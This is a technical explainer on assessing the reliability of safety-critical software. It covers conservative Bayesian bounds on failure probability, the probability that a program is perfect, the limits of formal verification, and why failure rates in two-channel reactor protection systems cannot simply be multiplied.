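P(no failure in the next m) = [a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ⁿ].

It remains to find the worst q. When the future is as long as the past, m = n, and we can write u for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that an imperfect program passes the first n demands. The expression becomes

[a + (1 − a)u²] / [a + (1 − a)u].

Its lowest point is where the derivative with respect to u is zero, which requires (1 − a)u² + 2au − a = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is u = √a / (1 + √a). At this point the whole expression equals 2u, so

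worst-case survival = 2√a / (1 + √a).

With a = 0.9, √a is about 0.949, and the program has at least a 97.4% chance of surviving as long again. With a = 0.5, the chance is at least 82.8%. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a critical system that has run for a year without failure in a fleet of cars. An assessor who initially gave the system a 50% chance of being perfect can now give it at least an 82.8% chance of another failure-free year, if the fleet stays the same size.

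The worst q lies between very small and very large values, as the table shows for a = 0.9 and a record of 1,000 failure-free demands.

| pfd if imperfect | Chance that the program is imperfect, given the record | Chance that an imperfect program fails in the next 1,000 demands | Overall chance of failure in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 9.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 9.1% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
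| 0.00072 | 5.1% | 51% | 2.6% |
| 0.002 | 1.5% | 86% | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.0005% | almost 100% | 0.0005% |

The most troubling possibility is a program with roughly an even chance of passing the test and the same chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands. A program with a very low pfd is less worrying because, although it would probably have passed the test, it will probably survive the next 1,000 demands too. A high pfd would be dangerous, but a program that had one would almost certainly have failed already.

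For a future k times as long as the past, the same steps give a worst case of (k + 1)uᵏ, where u solves

k(1 − a)uᵏ⁺¹ + (k + 1)auᵏ = a.

With a = 0.9 and k = 10, u is about 0.781 and the worst-case survival is 92.7%. The most damaging pfd is now about 0.00025, at which most imperfect programs would pass 1,000 demands and then fail within the next 10,000. With a = 0.5, the worst-case survival is 59.6%.

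As the future gets longer, the guarantee falls back towards a, the assessor's prior probability of perfection. For an unlimited future, no failure-free record, however long, can raise the guarantee above a, because some pfd is always low enough that the record is no evidence against it, yet high enough to cause a failure eventually.

The record is much more useful when the system will face few future demands. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a protection system that is expected to face 100 demands in its lifetime and has handled 1,000 test demands without failure, a realistic case for a reactor. The formula gives the system at least a 99.6% chance of completing its lifetime without failure if a = 0.9, and at least 97.4% if a = 0.5.

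The formula also shows how strong an assumption the uniform prior is. To guarantee an even chance that the software will survive as many demands again, the assessor needs a = 1/9, or about an 11% probability of perfection. An assessor with the uniform prior gets the same result with zero probability of perfection, because of how that prior spreads belief over small pfds.

#### From test flights to a fleet

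Failure-free testing helps less for an aircraft type than for a reactor. Rushby and colleagues suggest that an aircraft type may make around a thousand test flights before certification, while a successful type may make 100 million flights or more. Over such a long future, 1,000 failure-free flights add practically nothing to the floor. They argue that certifiers at first need confidence only for something like the first six months, when few aircraft are in service. If those months pass without failure, the longer record can support a prediction for the next six months with a larger fleet.

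Suppose that a = 0.9 and the new aircraft make 10,000 flights in the first six months. The guarantee for that period is 92.7%. If there are no failures, the record grows to 11,000 flights, and the guarantee for the next 11,000 is 97.4%. But a guarantee of 92.7% allows a 7.3% chance of a catastrophic failure within six months, which no certifier would knowingly accept. With a = 0.99, that chance is at most about 0.7%. The argument therefore depends heavily on a high probability of perfection, and Rushby and colleagues have values above 0.99 in mind.

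Multiplying the guarantees for successive periods would also give too low a figure. Ten periods at 97.4% each would give about 77%, even though the assessor could already guarantee 90% for the fleet's whole life before the first flight. Each period's guarantee assumes the most damaging pfd for that period, which gets lower as the record grows, and no single program could have all of these pfds.

### More beliefs, and records with failures

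An assessor may be able to justify prior probabilities besides a probability of perfection. Salako and Muhammad solve the CBI problem for an assessor who divides the range of possible pfds into any number of intervals and gives each one a probability. Earlier work had solved special cases, often with methods that looked unrelated.

Their first step is to show that one pfd per interval is enough. For any prior that fits the assessor's beliefs, one can choose a single pfd x₁ in the first interval, x₂ in the second and so on, move all of each interval's probability to its chosen point, and get exactly the same conclusion. The search over all possible distributions then becomes a search for one number in each interval. If the intervals have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and there have been n demands without failure, the assessor has to minimise

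Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ⁿ⁺ᵐ / Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ⁿ.

The solution depends on one special pfd, which we can call y*. Salako and Muhammad describe it as an attractor, because each interval's probability goes as close to y* as the interval allows. In an interval below y*, this is the upper end. In an interval above y*, it is the lower end. In the interval that contains y*, the probability goes to y* itself. The worst-case chance of surviving the next m demands is then

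(1 − y*)ᵐ × (n + m) / n.

When m = n, the last factor is 2, which agrees with the 2u in the earlier calculation. A probability of perfection is treated as probability assigned to an interval that contains only zero, so it must stay at zero.

This helps an assessor decide which extra beliefs are worth justifying. The assessor with a 0.9 probability of perfection might also give 0.09 to pfds between 0 and 0.0005 and 0.01 to anything higher. After 100 failure-free demands, this additional belief raises the guaranteed probability of no failure in the next 100 from 97.4% to 99.3%. After 1,000, it raises the guarantee for the next 1,000 only from 97.4% to 97.5%. The gain is smaller because the most damaging pfd is then about 0.0007, and the worst case can place the 0.09 at 0.0005, which is nearly as damaging.

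The attractor also shows that the 2011 calculation can understate the worst case. When Bishop and colleagues add a chance of perfection, they keep the 0.09 probability at a pfd of 0.0005 however long the record becomes, and their published proof covers only the case without perfection. After 10,000 failure-free demands, the worst case has the 0.09 at a pfd of about 0.0001, because a program with a pfd of 0.0005 would almost certainly have failed by then. This change raises the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand nearly tenfold, from about 0.0000004 to 0.0000036. Their figures are safe for shorter records, up to around 2,000 demands in this example.

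Salako and Muhammad stress that the assessor's actual beliefs are the interval probabilities. Each of these worst-case priors is just one way to fill in the rest of the distribution. No sensible person would believe that only three or four values of the pfd are possible, as these priors imply, but the assessor has no grounds to rule out the conclusions they lead to. If the assessor could justify probabilities for finer and finer intervals, the CBI result would approach the ordinary Bayesian one.

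Under Littlewood and Wright's uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 failure-free demands to claim a 99% chance of surviving the next 46. Salako and Muhammad keep only three of that prior's probabilities: those for pfds below one in a million, between one in a million and 0.0001, and above 0.0001. In the worst case over all priors that agree on these three probabilities, the same claim needs 46,861 failure-free demands, so the uniform prior's other details reduced the required testing by more than 42,000 demands.

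#### When the program fails

If the program fails r times, each term in the two sums also contains the factor xᵢʳ, the chance of those failures for a program with pfd xᵢ. This factor is zero for a perfect program, so a single failure eliminates the probability of perfection. If the assessor had no other beliefs, the guarantee then drops to zero, no matter how many successes there were, because the rest of the probability might all belong to a pfd close to 1.

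This seems unreasonable, because a program that has handled thousands of demands and failed once does not fail on almost every demand. Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI can only be as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. A program with a pfd near 1 would be extremely unlikely to produce such a record, but once the failure rules out perfection, this assessor has given no probability to a better explanation. The assessor needs to have said beforehand, in some detail, how bad the program might be if it were not perfect.

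Even a prior belief that the pfd could be very close to zero may not help much after a failure. A program with such a low pfd would hardly ever fail, so seeing a failure almost eliminates the probability assigned to those values. In the worst case, the lowest interval above perfection therefore contributes nothing, and the assessor has to rely on beliefs about higher pfds. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the guarantee can then approach 90.5% as successes accumulate after a failure. In another, with looser beliefs about the higher pfds, it can never exceed 0.0045%.

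Strigini and Povyakalo expect some people to object that a single failure should not destroy so much confidence. They consider this large loss of confidence an advantage, because it matches what happens to critical products in practice. If software reputed to be practically free of faults fails in service, its owners normally withdraw it and look for the fault. They may find that the software was not to blame, or that the fault causes failures rarely enough to tolerate. If they repair the software, the new version needs a new prior. In each case they have to give up the old argument, or at least defend it again.

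### Conservative for which claim?

No prior is conservative for every purpose. The table shows this for an assessor who believes only that the software has a 0.9 probability of being perfect and who has seen 1,000 failure-free demands.

| Claim | Most damaging pfd if imperfect | Worst-case probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| The next demand will succeed | about 0.001 | 99.996% |
| The next 1,000 demands will succeed | 0.00072 | 97.4% |
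| The next 10,000 demands will succeed | 0.00025 | 92.7% |
| The pfd is no higher than 0.001 | just above 0.001 | 96.1% |
| The program is perfect | just above 0 | 90% |

An assessor who found the worst prior for the next 1,000 demands and then used it for other claims would be too optimistic. With that prior, the chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands and the probability that the program is perfect are both 94.9%, but the true worst cases are 92.7% and 90%, respectively. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against reusing a prior in this way.

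Bishop and colleagues calculate a "conservative" probability of perfection from the prior that is meant to be worst for the next demand. They conclude that a long enough failure-free record can bring confidence in perfection as close to certainty as one likes. This is wrong for the assessor with 0.9 on perfection and 0.09 on pfds up to 0.0005. The 0.09 might belong to a pfd too small for any realistic test to reveal. The record can then eliminate only the remaining 0.01, so the guaranteed probability of perfection cannot rise above 0.9 / 0.99, about 91%.

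Other shortcuts are too pessimistic. An assessor might take the worst-case probability of failure on the next demand, about 0.000039 in the table's example, and treat it as the program's true pfd for the next 10,000 demands. This gives a survival chance of (1 − 0.000039)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 68%, although the assessor could guarantee 92.7%. Bishop and colleagues call this kind of calculation incorrect, and it loses most of the benefit of possible perfection. It is still safe, because a program that may be perfect is more likely to survive a long run than one whose pfd is known to equal the first program's average.

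CBI is also closely related to other statistical methods that use similar mathematics for different purposes. One of these, *robust Bayesian analysis*, studies how much a conclusion depends on uncertain inputs such as the prior. The analyst calculates the lowest and highest posterior probabilities over a set of priors, and if the two are close, it hardly matters which prior is right. For the 1,000 demands in the table, the range is from 97.4% to almost 100%. An assessor using CBI checks only whether the lower figure is high enough. If the plant requires a 95% chance of no failure, the assessor can accept the program without settling what an imperfect one would be like. If it requires 99%, the assessor cannot yet accept the program, even though many of the priors that fit their beliefs would allow it.

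Salako and Muhammad describe this as a special case of a general rule for cautious decisions, which is to choose the action whose worst expected result is best. Here the actions are accepting and rejecting the program. They also mention *imprecise probability*, which lets the assessor give a range for each belief instead of a single number. An assessor who hesitates between 0.8 and 0.9 for the probability of perfection could state both. The lower value would then determine the guaranteed probability that the program runs without failure for as long again, which would be 94.4%.

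The same methods can test assumptions other than the prior. All the calculations above treat demands as independent, but *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies CBI to tests whose results may depend on one another. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that regulators could compare a developer's prediction with the worst case to see how much the prediction depends on the developer's choice of prior.

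## Where can a number for the probability of perfection come from?

These calculations have so far assumed a probability of perfection of 0.9. Someone has to justify that number to a regulator, and the most readily available evidence is the failure-free record.

### Can testing supply the number?

Suppose an assessor gives the shutdown program a 0.9 probability of perfection and thinks that, if it is imperfect, its pfd is one in a billion. A perfect program is certain to handle a million demands without failure, but the imperfect one has a 99.9% chance of doing the same. After a million failure-free demands, the probability of perfection is therefore

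0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999) = 0.90009.

It would take about 2.4 billion failure-free demands to reach 0.99. Another assessor might think that an imperfect program would have a pfd of 0.0001. Such a program has less than one chance in 10⁴³ of surviving a million demands, so the same record makes this assessor practically certain of perfection. The two assessors disagree only about how likely an imperfect program is to fail, and a million failure-free demands cannot show which of them is right.

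Littlewood and Rushby cite the more encouraging result that, as a failure-free record grows, people should increasingly attribute it to perfection rather than to a tiny pfd. This is true for any single prior that gives perfection some probability, but how long the record must be depends on how low an imperfect program's pfd might be, which the assessor doesn't know.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, apply conservative Bayesian inference to this problem. Their assessor states a probability of perfection, a, and a probability x that the pfd is above some value y. In the worst case, the x belongs to a pfd of y, and the remaining 1 − a − x belongs to a pfd too close to zero for any test to reveal. After n failure-free demands, the guaranteed probability of perfection is

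a / [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ].

With a = 0.9 and a 0.05 probability that the pfd is above 0.001, the guarantee rises to 92.9% after 1,000 failure-free demands. The guarantee cannot exceed 0.9 / 0.95, or about 94.7%, however long the test continues.

Zhao and colleagues think this is too pessimistic to be very useful in practice. They doubt that a reasonable assessor would hold the worst-case prior, which puts 5% of the probability on one exact pfd just above zero and another 5% on one near 0.001. People rarely have grounds to believe in an exact pfd other than zero, though an exception might be a troublesome event that occurs at a known frequency, such as a leap second. They therefore invite the assessor to "prune" the set of priors before seeing any test results, keeping only those that spread belief smoothly over all the pfds above zero.

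To illustrate the effect, they use the *beta distributions*, a flexible family of smooth curves between 0 and 1. Smoothness alone hardly helps, because the worst beta curve is U-shaped, with belief concentrated near 0 and 1. It leaves the guarantee at 94.8% even after 100,000 demands. The results improve only when they also rule out U-shaped curves and keep those with a single peak. Zhao's (2016) doctoral thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, which includes this work, gives the following results for the same two beliefs.

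| Failure-free demands | Guaranteed probability of perfection, all priors | Guaranteed probability of perfection, single-peaked beta priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| 10,000 | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| 100,000 | 94.7% | 99.92% |

The result depends almost entirely on ruling out U-shaped curves, which limits how much belief can be placed near zero. Under the worst prior that remains, an imperfect program has a 50% chance of a pfd below 0.001 but only about a 0.07% chance of one below one in a million. That is hard to reconcile with the IBM study in which a third of the faults would each show up about once in 5,000 years. The faults left in a safety system after years of debugging probably cause failures only rarely, so an assessor could reasonably place much of their belief near zero. Zhao accepts that a regulator might find the beta family unreasonably restrictive and offers it only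 as an illustration.

### The developers' earlier systems

Developers of safety systems often point to their track record. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of earlier systems to estimate what proportion of a development process's programs are perfect. It assumes that the same process produced all of these systems, and that they solve similar problems.

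Zhao's thesis begins with a simplified version in which every imperfect program has the same pfd, q. If g is the proportion of perfect programs, the chance that k earlier systems all handle n demands without failure is

[g + (1 − g)(1 − q)ⁿ]ᵏ.

With q = 0.001 and n = 10,000, an imperfect program would almost certainly have failed, so the chance of k clean records in a row is very nearly gᵏ. A process that gets 90% of its programs perfect has about a 35% chance of producing ten clean records in a row, compared with 90% for a process that gets 99% of them perfect. For 50 clean records, the chances are 0.5% and 60% respectively.

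Suppose the assessor initially sees a 5% chance that g is below 90%, a 5% chance that it is between 90% and 99%, and a 90% chance that it is above 99%. In the worst case, ten clean records reduce the probability that g is below 90% from 5% to 2.1%, and 50 reduce it to 0.05%. Extending each of the ten records to a million demands makes practically no difference, because ten thousand demands were already enough to expose an imperfect program.

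However, this depends on q. If an imperfect program has a pfd of one in a million, ten systems with 10,000 clean demands each reduce the doubt only from 5% to 4.96%. The obstacle is the same as for a single program, since hardly any imperfect programs would have failed in that many demands.

The fuller version of the model lets imperfect programs have any pfd. It needs only one more quantity, r, the proportion of programs that are imperfect but would still pass n demands. The chance of k clean records is then (g + r)ᵏ. This chance depends only on the sum of g and r, so clean records favour processes whose programs pass, whether or not the programs are perfect.

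This leads to a strange result in one of Zhao's examples, where ten clean records raise the doubt about g from 5% to 5.7%. The assessor has stated too few beliefs in advance, so the worst case includes a process that makes slightly under 90% of its programs perfect and all the others good enough to pass. The clean records make that process more plausible. To prevent this, the assessor has to state more beliefs about g and put a firm upper limit on r.

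Zhao imagines a regulator and a plant owner negotiating over these numbers after 50 clean records. The owner starts with a 5% doubt that g reaches 90% and the regulator with 10%, and the regulator is also somewhat more sceptical about the other beliefs. But they disagree mainly about the limit on r. The owner is certain that r is at most 0.91%, while the regulator won't accept a limit below 9.8%. As a result, the 50 records reduce the owner's doubt from 5% to 0.05% but raise the regulator's from 10% to 11%. It's not obvious what evidence could settle that disagreement, because r depends on how many programs passed their tests despite having a fault.

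Assessors would also rarely have fifty comparable systems. A company that builds reactor protection software may have produced only a few generations of it. Zhao suggests that one shutdown system used at many different plants, including chemical plants, might supply more cases if someone can show that the plants are similar enough. The thesis leaves judgements of similarity to the assessor. Zhao and colleagues also mention "quasi-perfection", a pfd close enough to zero for some practical purposes, so assessors need not distinguish perfect programs from extremely reliable ones.

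### What aircraft certification may be measuring

Aircraft software has a much longer track record, and Rushby thinks its certification already works by producing evidence of perfection. The guidance, DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do. In slides on the theory, Rushby and colleagues list the number of assurance objectives for each level beside the failure rate that level is supposed to achieve.

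| Level | Objectives | Target failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | one in 1,000 |
| C | 62 | one in 100,000 |
| B | 69 | one in 10 million |
| A | 71 | one in a billion |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, plus stricter rules about who checks the work, yet its target failure rate is a hundred times lower. It seems unlikely that two objectives remove 99% of failures, but they could add to certifiers' confidence that the software is perfect. Suppose faulty Level A software would fail once in 10 million hours. Meeting the target of one failure in a billion hours then requires a probability of imperfection of 0.01, which seems easier to defend than a measured failure rate as low as the target.

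Littlewood and Rushby say that historical experience supports the use of highly assured software where failures must be this rare. Rushby and colleagues report that by 2014 the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, and that Airbus's flight-control systems had apparently had no critical failure where engineers used diverse versions of the software. With 95% confidence, 62 million flights without a critical failure would show a rate below about one in 20 million flights. At a little under two hours a flight, that is one in 40 million hours, which is 25 times too high to demonstrate the target.

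It is even weaker as evidence of perfection, because one of the diverse versions could have failed while another kept the aircraft safe. For learning about a development process, the number of programs also matters more than the number of flights, as in Zhao's calculation with ten systems, and the A320 family adds millions of flights but only a handful of programs. Another Airbus model provides a counterexample. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 accident to an A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in which software mishandled spikes in sensor data. That software had no diverse backup, and its makers have since revised it.

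Rushby and colleagues (2014) propose testing the theory by asking certifiers the question about 100 imagined systems for each kind of flaw, or by counting how many real systems have been in use without such a failure. Researchers would then combine the results into a probability of perfection for the whole of DO-178C, and see whether certifiers agree that the completed model describes what they do.

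The paper is a proposal and reports no results. Two years later, Zhao found many published models that used a probability of perfection but none for estimating one. Rushby and colleagues acknowledge that both of the ways they planned to get the numbers have weaknesses. When counting systems that have never failed, it is hard to tell a perfect program from a very reliable one. If certifiers accepted the model, that would confirm that it describes how they think, but their beliefs could still be wrong.

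Imagining 100 systems may also be too coarse a scale. Suppose there are ten kinds of flaw and a certifier answers "one in 100" for each. The program could then have up to a 10% chance of being imperfect. To get the total below 1%, the answers have to average less than one in 1,000, which someone picturing 100 systems would probably struggle to tell from zero.

### What a proof leaves open

Proof has an advantage over all of this evidence because it covers every input, including combinations that might occur once in 5,000 years. If it establishes that the shutdown program never fails to send the signal, it rules out a pfd of one in a billion as firmly as a pfd of 0.1. But a machine-checked proof shows only that a formal description of the program meets a written specification, so an assessor also has to consider what could be wrong outside the proof.

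The most familiar worry is that the specification may be wrong. Zhao gives the example of a program that has to calculate the sine of an angle to within 5% and never return a value above 1. If the programmer and the author of the specification both forget the second condition, the proof will succeed for a program that sometimes returns 1.03. Careful review may not catch such mistakes. In an experiment with several versions of one program, the developers specified one version formally but missed an equation with the wrong sign in their reviews, and the error reached the test phase.

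A proof also relies on a model of the hardware and the environment. The engineers might assume that a pressure sensor always reports either a true reading or an error, when a real sensor can freeze at its last value. The verified program would then behave as they proved but use the wrong pressure.

The proof usually doesn't cover all of the code. The program may need an operating system, a compiler and routines to read the sensors, and Zhao's analysis covers only the source code. Littlewood and Rushby point out that verification can stop at the abstract design or continue to the executable code, and that what it leaves out should affect the assessor's probability of perfection.

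Finally, the tool that checks the proof is itself a program. If it rejects a true statement, the engineers lose time, but if it accepts a false one, they may approve a faulty program. Even so, machines have often been better than people at checking proofs. For example, proofs published in 1982 about how computers can keep their clocks synchronised had passed peer review, but other researchers later found errors in them while restating the arguments for an automated theorem prover.

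A program with an accepted proof can be imperfect only if at least one of these four things has gone wrong, so its probability of imperfection is at most the sum of their probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby repeat Rushby's suggestion that values from 0.01 to 0.0001 are credible for a thoroughly analysed channel. For the sum to be 0.01, the four probabilities must average 1 in 400. For it to be 0.0001, they must average 1 in 40,000. Given Rushby's own concern about wrong requirements, a value of 0.0001 would need extraordinary confidence in the specification.

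Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. They therefore use 0.01 in their own example and call it very conservative.

### Faults in verified software

We can check that range against the faults found in programs that already had proofs. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program they translate. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, ran them through different compilers and compared the results. They found hundreds of faults in ordinary compilers. The faults they found in CompCert were in its front end, which the developers had not verified.

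Another CompCert fault came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. The compiler could therefore produce an instruction that does not exist, though the next tool in the chain rejected it. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent on testing had found no wrong translation in a newer version of CompCert, the only compiler in the study with that result.

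*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified projects for software that runs across several computers. It reported 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Most were at the boundary where verified code meets the operating system, the network or other unverified code. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools, including one that could make a prover crash look like a successful proof. The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols after months of searching.

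All four of these systems turned out to be imperfect. That would be strong evidence against a claimed 0.01 probability of imperfection for similar software, but they are a poor sample for judging a reactor's shutdown program. They are large and depend on a lot of unverified code, and many of their bugs would not count as critical failures. A shutdown channel with a few hundred lines of code and no operating system has far less of the boundary with unverified code, where most of the bugs were.

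The studies support the idea that proof removes faults from the parts it covers, though they cannot show that those parts are perfect, for the same reason that a million failure-free demands could not. They give much less support to a low probability of imperfection for a complete system just because it contains a proof. An assessor who wants to defend a value of 0.01 would do better to list everything outside the proof and explain why each item is unlikely to contain a critical fault.

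### Compared with which programs?

A more general objection is that any such number, such as one imperfect program in 100, depends on which class of programs we count. The shutdown program belongs to the class of nuclear protection software, and also to the classes of formally verified programs, programs under 1,000 lines and programs by this particular team. The proportion of perfect programs could be different in each class, and the mathematics doesn't determine which class to use. Statisticians call this the *reference-class problem*.

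Littlewood and Rushby's population of possible programs could in principle supply the number, but nobody can draw a sample from it. Zhao notes that random samples of programs are unknown in software engineering outside small experiments.

A pfd has the same weakness, since it depends on which population of demands the assessor has in mind, but demands are much easier to study than earlier programs. A plant can log demands, a simulator can generate thousands more, and the tester sees whether the program handled each one correctly. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody knows for certain which earlier programs were perfect, even after long use without a failure.

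It is better to treat the probability of perfection as a degree of belief about this one program and to use the various classes of programs as evidence. Zhao suggests starting with the average of the assessor's beliefs about the population, then updating it with evidence about the program itself.

The choice of class still affects the result. Suppose the assessor cannot decide between a class in which 0.1% of programs are imperfect and one in which 10% are. Giving them equal weight produces a probability of imperfection of about 5%, almost all of it from the worse class. To claim 1%, the assessor would have to give the worse class a weight of no more than about 9% and justify that weight.

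Evidence about the particular program can improve on that starting point, but clean test results might not help much, so most of the improvement has to come from proof and analysis. To decide how much weight to give a proof, the assessor will want to know how often similar proofs have missed something, and must then decide which proofs are similar. The reply therefore justifies the number as an opinion but gives a regulator little reason to share it. In Zhao's imagined negotiation, at least, the regulator and the plant owner could see that they disagreed mostly about how many imperfect programs would pass the tests.

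## Why can one channel's failure rate be multiplied by the other's chance of imperfection?

A regulator who doubts that a program's chance of imperfection is as low as 0.0001 might still accept 0.01 for a very simple one. Alone, that figure supports only a weak claim, because an imperfect program might fail on every demand. Littlewood and Rushby showed that if the simple program backs up a second channel that rarely fails, the assessor can make a much stronger claim by multiplying 0.01 by the second channel's pfd. Multiplying the pfds of two ordinary programs is still a mistake.

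### Two ways to shut down a reactor

The idea grew out of Littlewood's work in the early 1990s on the assessment of Sizewell B. The reactor there has a primary protection system run by software and a secondary one that is hard-wired. Either can shut the reactor down, so they form a *two-channel system*, also called one-out-of-two or 1oo2. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages its spare components. The secondary system does much less. In 1989 the minister Michael Spicer told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults in the plant and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

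The size of the primary software worried some specialists. The Independent reported that Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of a group on safety-critical software, called it "unsatisfactory" to rely on so much code. A minister later promised, in an answer recorded in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software's use until the operator had made an acceptable safety case.

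Nobody thought it plausible to claim that the primary system's 100,000 lines of code were perfect, so the requirement was a pfd no worse than 0.001. The secondary system was simple enough that its designers might have claimed it had no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby expected regulators to reject such a claim if it was made with certainty, but thought regulators might accept high confidence in it. An assessor would then have a pfd for one channel and a probability of perfection for the other, and would need a way to combine them.

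### Why two failure rates do not multiply

If two channels each fail on one demand in 1,000, both fail on the same demand one time in a million only if their failures are independent. Independence means that one channel's failure on a demand does not change the chance that the other fails on it too.

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, working separately, wrote the programs from the same specification. Each program decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust. Six programs never failed, and all but four were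 right on more than 99.9% of the tests.

If the programs failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 127 tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, compared with the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

Some pairs of programs were far worse than the average. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and one of the California programs failed 936 times, including on all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same test. A two-channel system built from this pair would have been no more reliable than the Virginia program alone. In another pair, the programs failed 2,297 and 260 times but never on the same test.

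Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. These shared mistakes did not come from copying or, in Knight and Leveson's opinion, from flaws in the specification. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

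The experiment covered one problem, and the programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that writing several versions is useless, only that the benefit may be smaller than independence predicts. Littlewood and Rushby cite experiments by the same two researchers in which the benefit was considerable on average. But an assessor needs to know about one particular pair, which might be the pair that never failed together or the one that failed together 323 times. (The question has become topical again, because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) points out.)

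Eckhardt and Lee had already suggested an explanation in 1985, that some demands are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on demand x, if the program is drawn at random from all those a team might have written. The average pfd of such programs is the average of θ over the operational profile. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on demand x is θ(x)². The average of θ² equals the square of θ's average plus θ's variance, so multiplying the average pfds gives the right answer only if every demand is equally hard.

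For example, suppose that one demand in 100 is hard, and that a random program has a 0.1 chance of failing on each hard demand and never fails on the others. Its pfd is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The chance that two programs both fail is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is 100 times the product of their pfds.

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that find different demands hard, perhaps because they use different methods. The result is

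system pfd = pfd of A × pfd of B + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance in the last term is positive if the demands that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the other. It can also be negative. If the two teams in the example had no hard demands in common, their programs would never fail together. But Littlewood and Povyakalo write in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (2012) that they know of no way to establish a negative covariance with high confidence for a real system. Measuring the covariance by testing seems as hard as measuring the system's pfd directly, and testers who could measure the pfd directly would not need the formula.

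British regulators received similar advice from a study group on nuclear safety. Its report, *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), calls claims of extreme reliability based on complete independence "not believable". It adds that only an extremely simple backup, possibly hard-wired, could plausibly be free of some kinds of design fault.

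### The two steps of the proof

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let pA be A's pfd and pB the probability that B is imperfect, and suppose for now that the assessor knows both values. There are four possibilities on a random demand.

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | system succeeds | system succeeds |
| A fails | system succeeds | system may fail |

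Only one of the four can lead to a failure of the system, so

system pfd = P(system fails, if A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect).

Littlewood and Rushby replace the first factor with 1. An imperfect B might fail on one demand in a million or on all of them, and the assessor has no evidence about which. They therefore assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This leaves

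system pfd ≤ P(A fails, if B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

The other step is to replace "P(A fails, if B is imperfect)" with plain pA. If B is imperfect, there is at least one demand somewhere on which it would fail. That is a fact about B as a whole, and it gives no information about the demand that has just arrived. A's chance of failing on this demand is therefore still pA, and

system pfd ≤ pA × pB.

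Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, compare this to drawing balls from two urns. The first urn contains demands, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The second contains all the programs that B's developers might have written, with a black ball for each one that isn't good enough. Drawing a black ball from the second urn does not make drawing one from the first any more likely.

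This step would not work if we replaced B's imperfection with B's failure. In the example with hard demands, if B fails on a demand, the demand must be hard, so A's chance of failing on it rises from 0.001 to 0.1. Learning only that B is imperfect leaves A's chance of failure at 0.001.

If B has a fault, it probably affects the same demands that are hard for A, but this can only raise the system's pfd to the bound, not above it, because the first step already assumed that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Suppose that A has a pfd of 0.001 and fails only on hard demands, and that B has a 0.01 chance of being imperfect. If an imperfect B would fail on every hard demand, the system's pfd is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, which equals the bound. If an imperfect B would fail on only a random tenth of the hard demands, the system's pfd is 0.000001.

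The drawback is that the formula treats B as useless if it has any fault, even a minor one that matters once in a million demands. The bound also applies only to demands that both channels are supposed to handle. Suppose that, at a plant like Sizewell B, one demand in 100 comes from a rare fault that only the primary system covers. If the primary system's pfd on those demands is 0.001, they contribute 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 to the system's pfd, however good the secondary system is. That is as much as the whole product in the previous example.

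### Why a valid proof is not enough

The argument would fail if an assessor replaced perfection with a property that is easier to check, such as "B has a valid proof", and multiplied pA by the probability that the proof is flawed. The second step would still hold, because the validity of the proof also seems to be a fact about B as a whole. But the table of four possibilities would not hold, because a program with a valid proof can still fail if the specification is wrong, so the system might fail even when the proof is valid.

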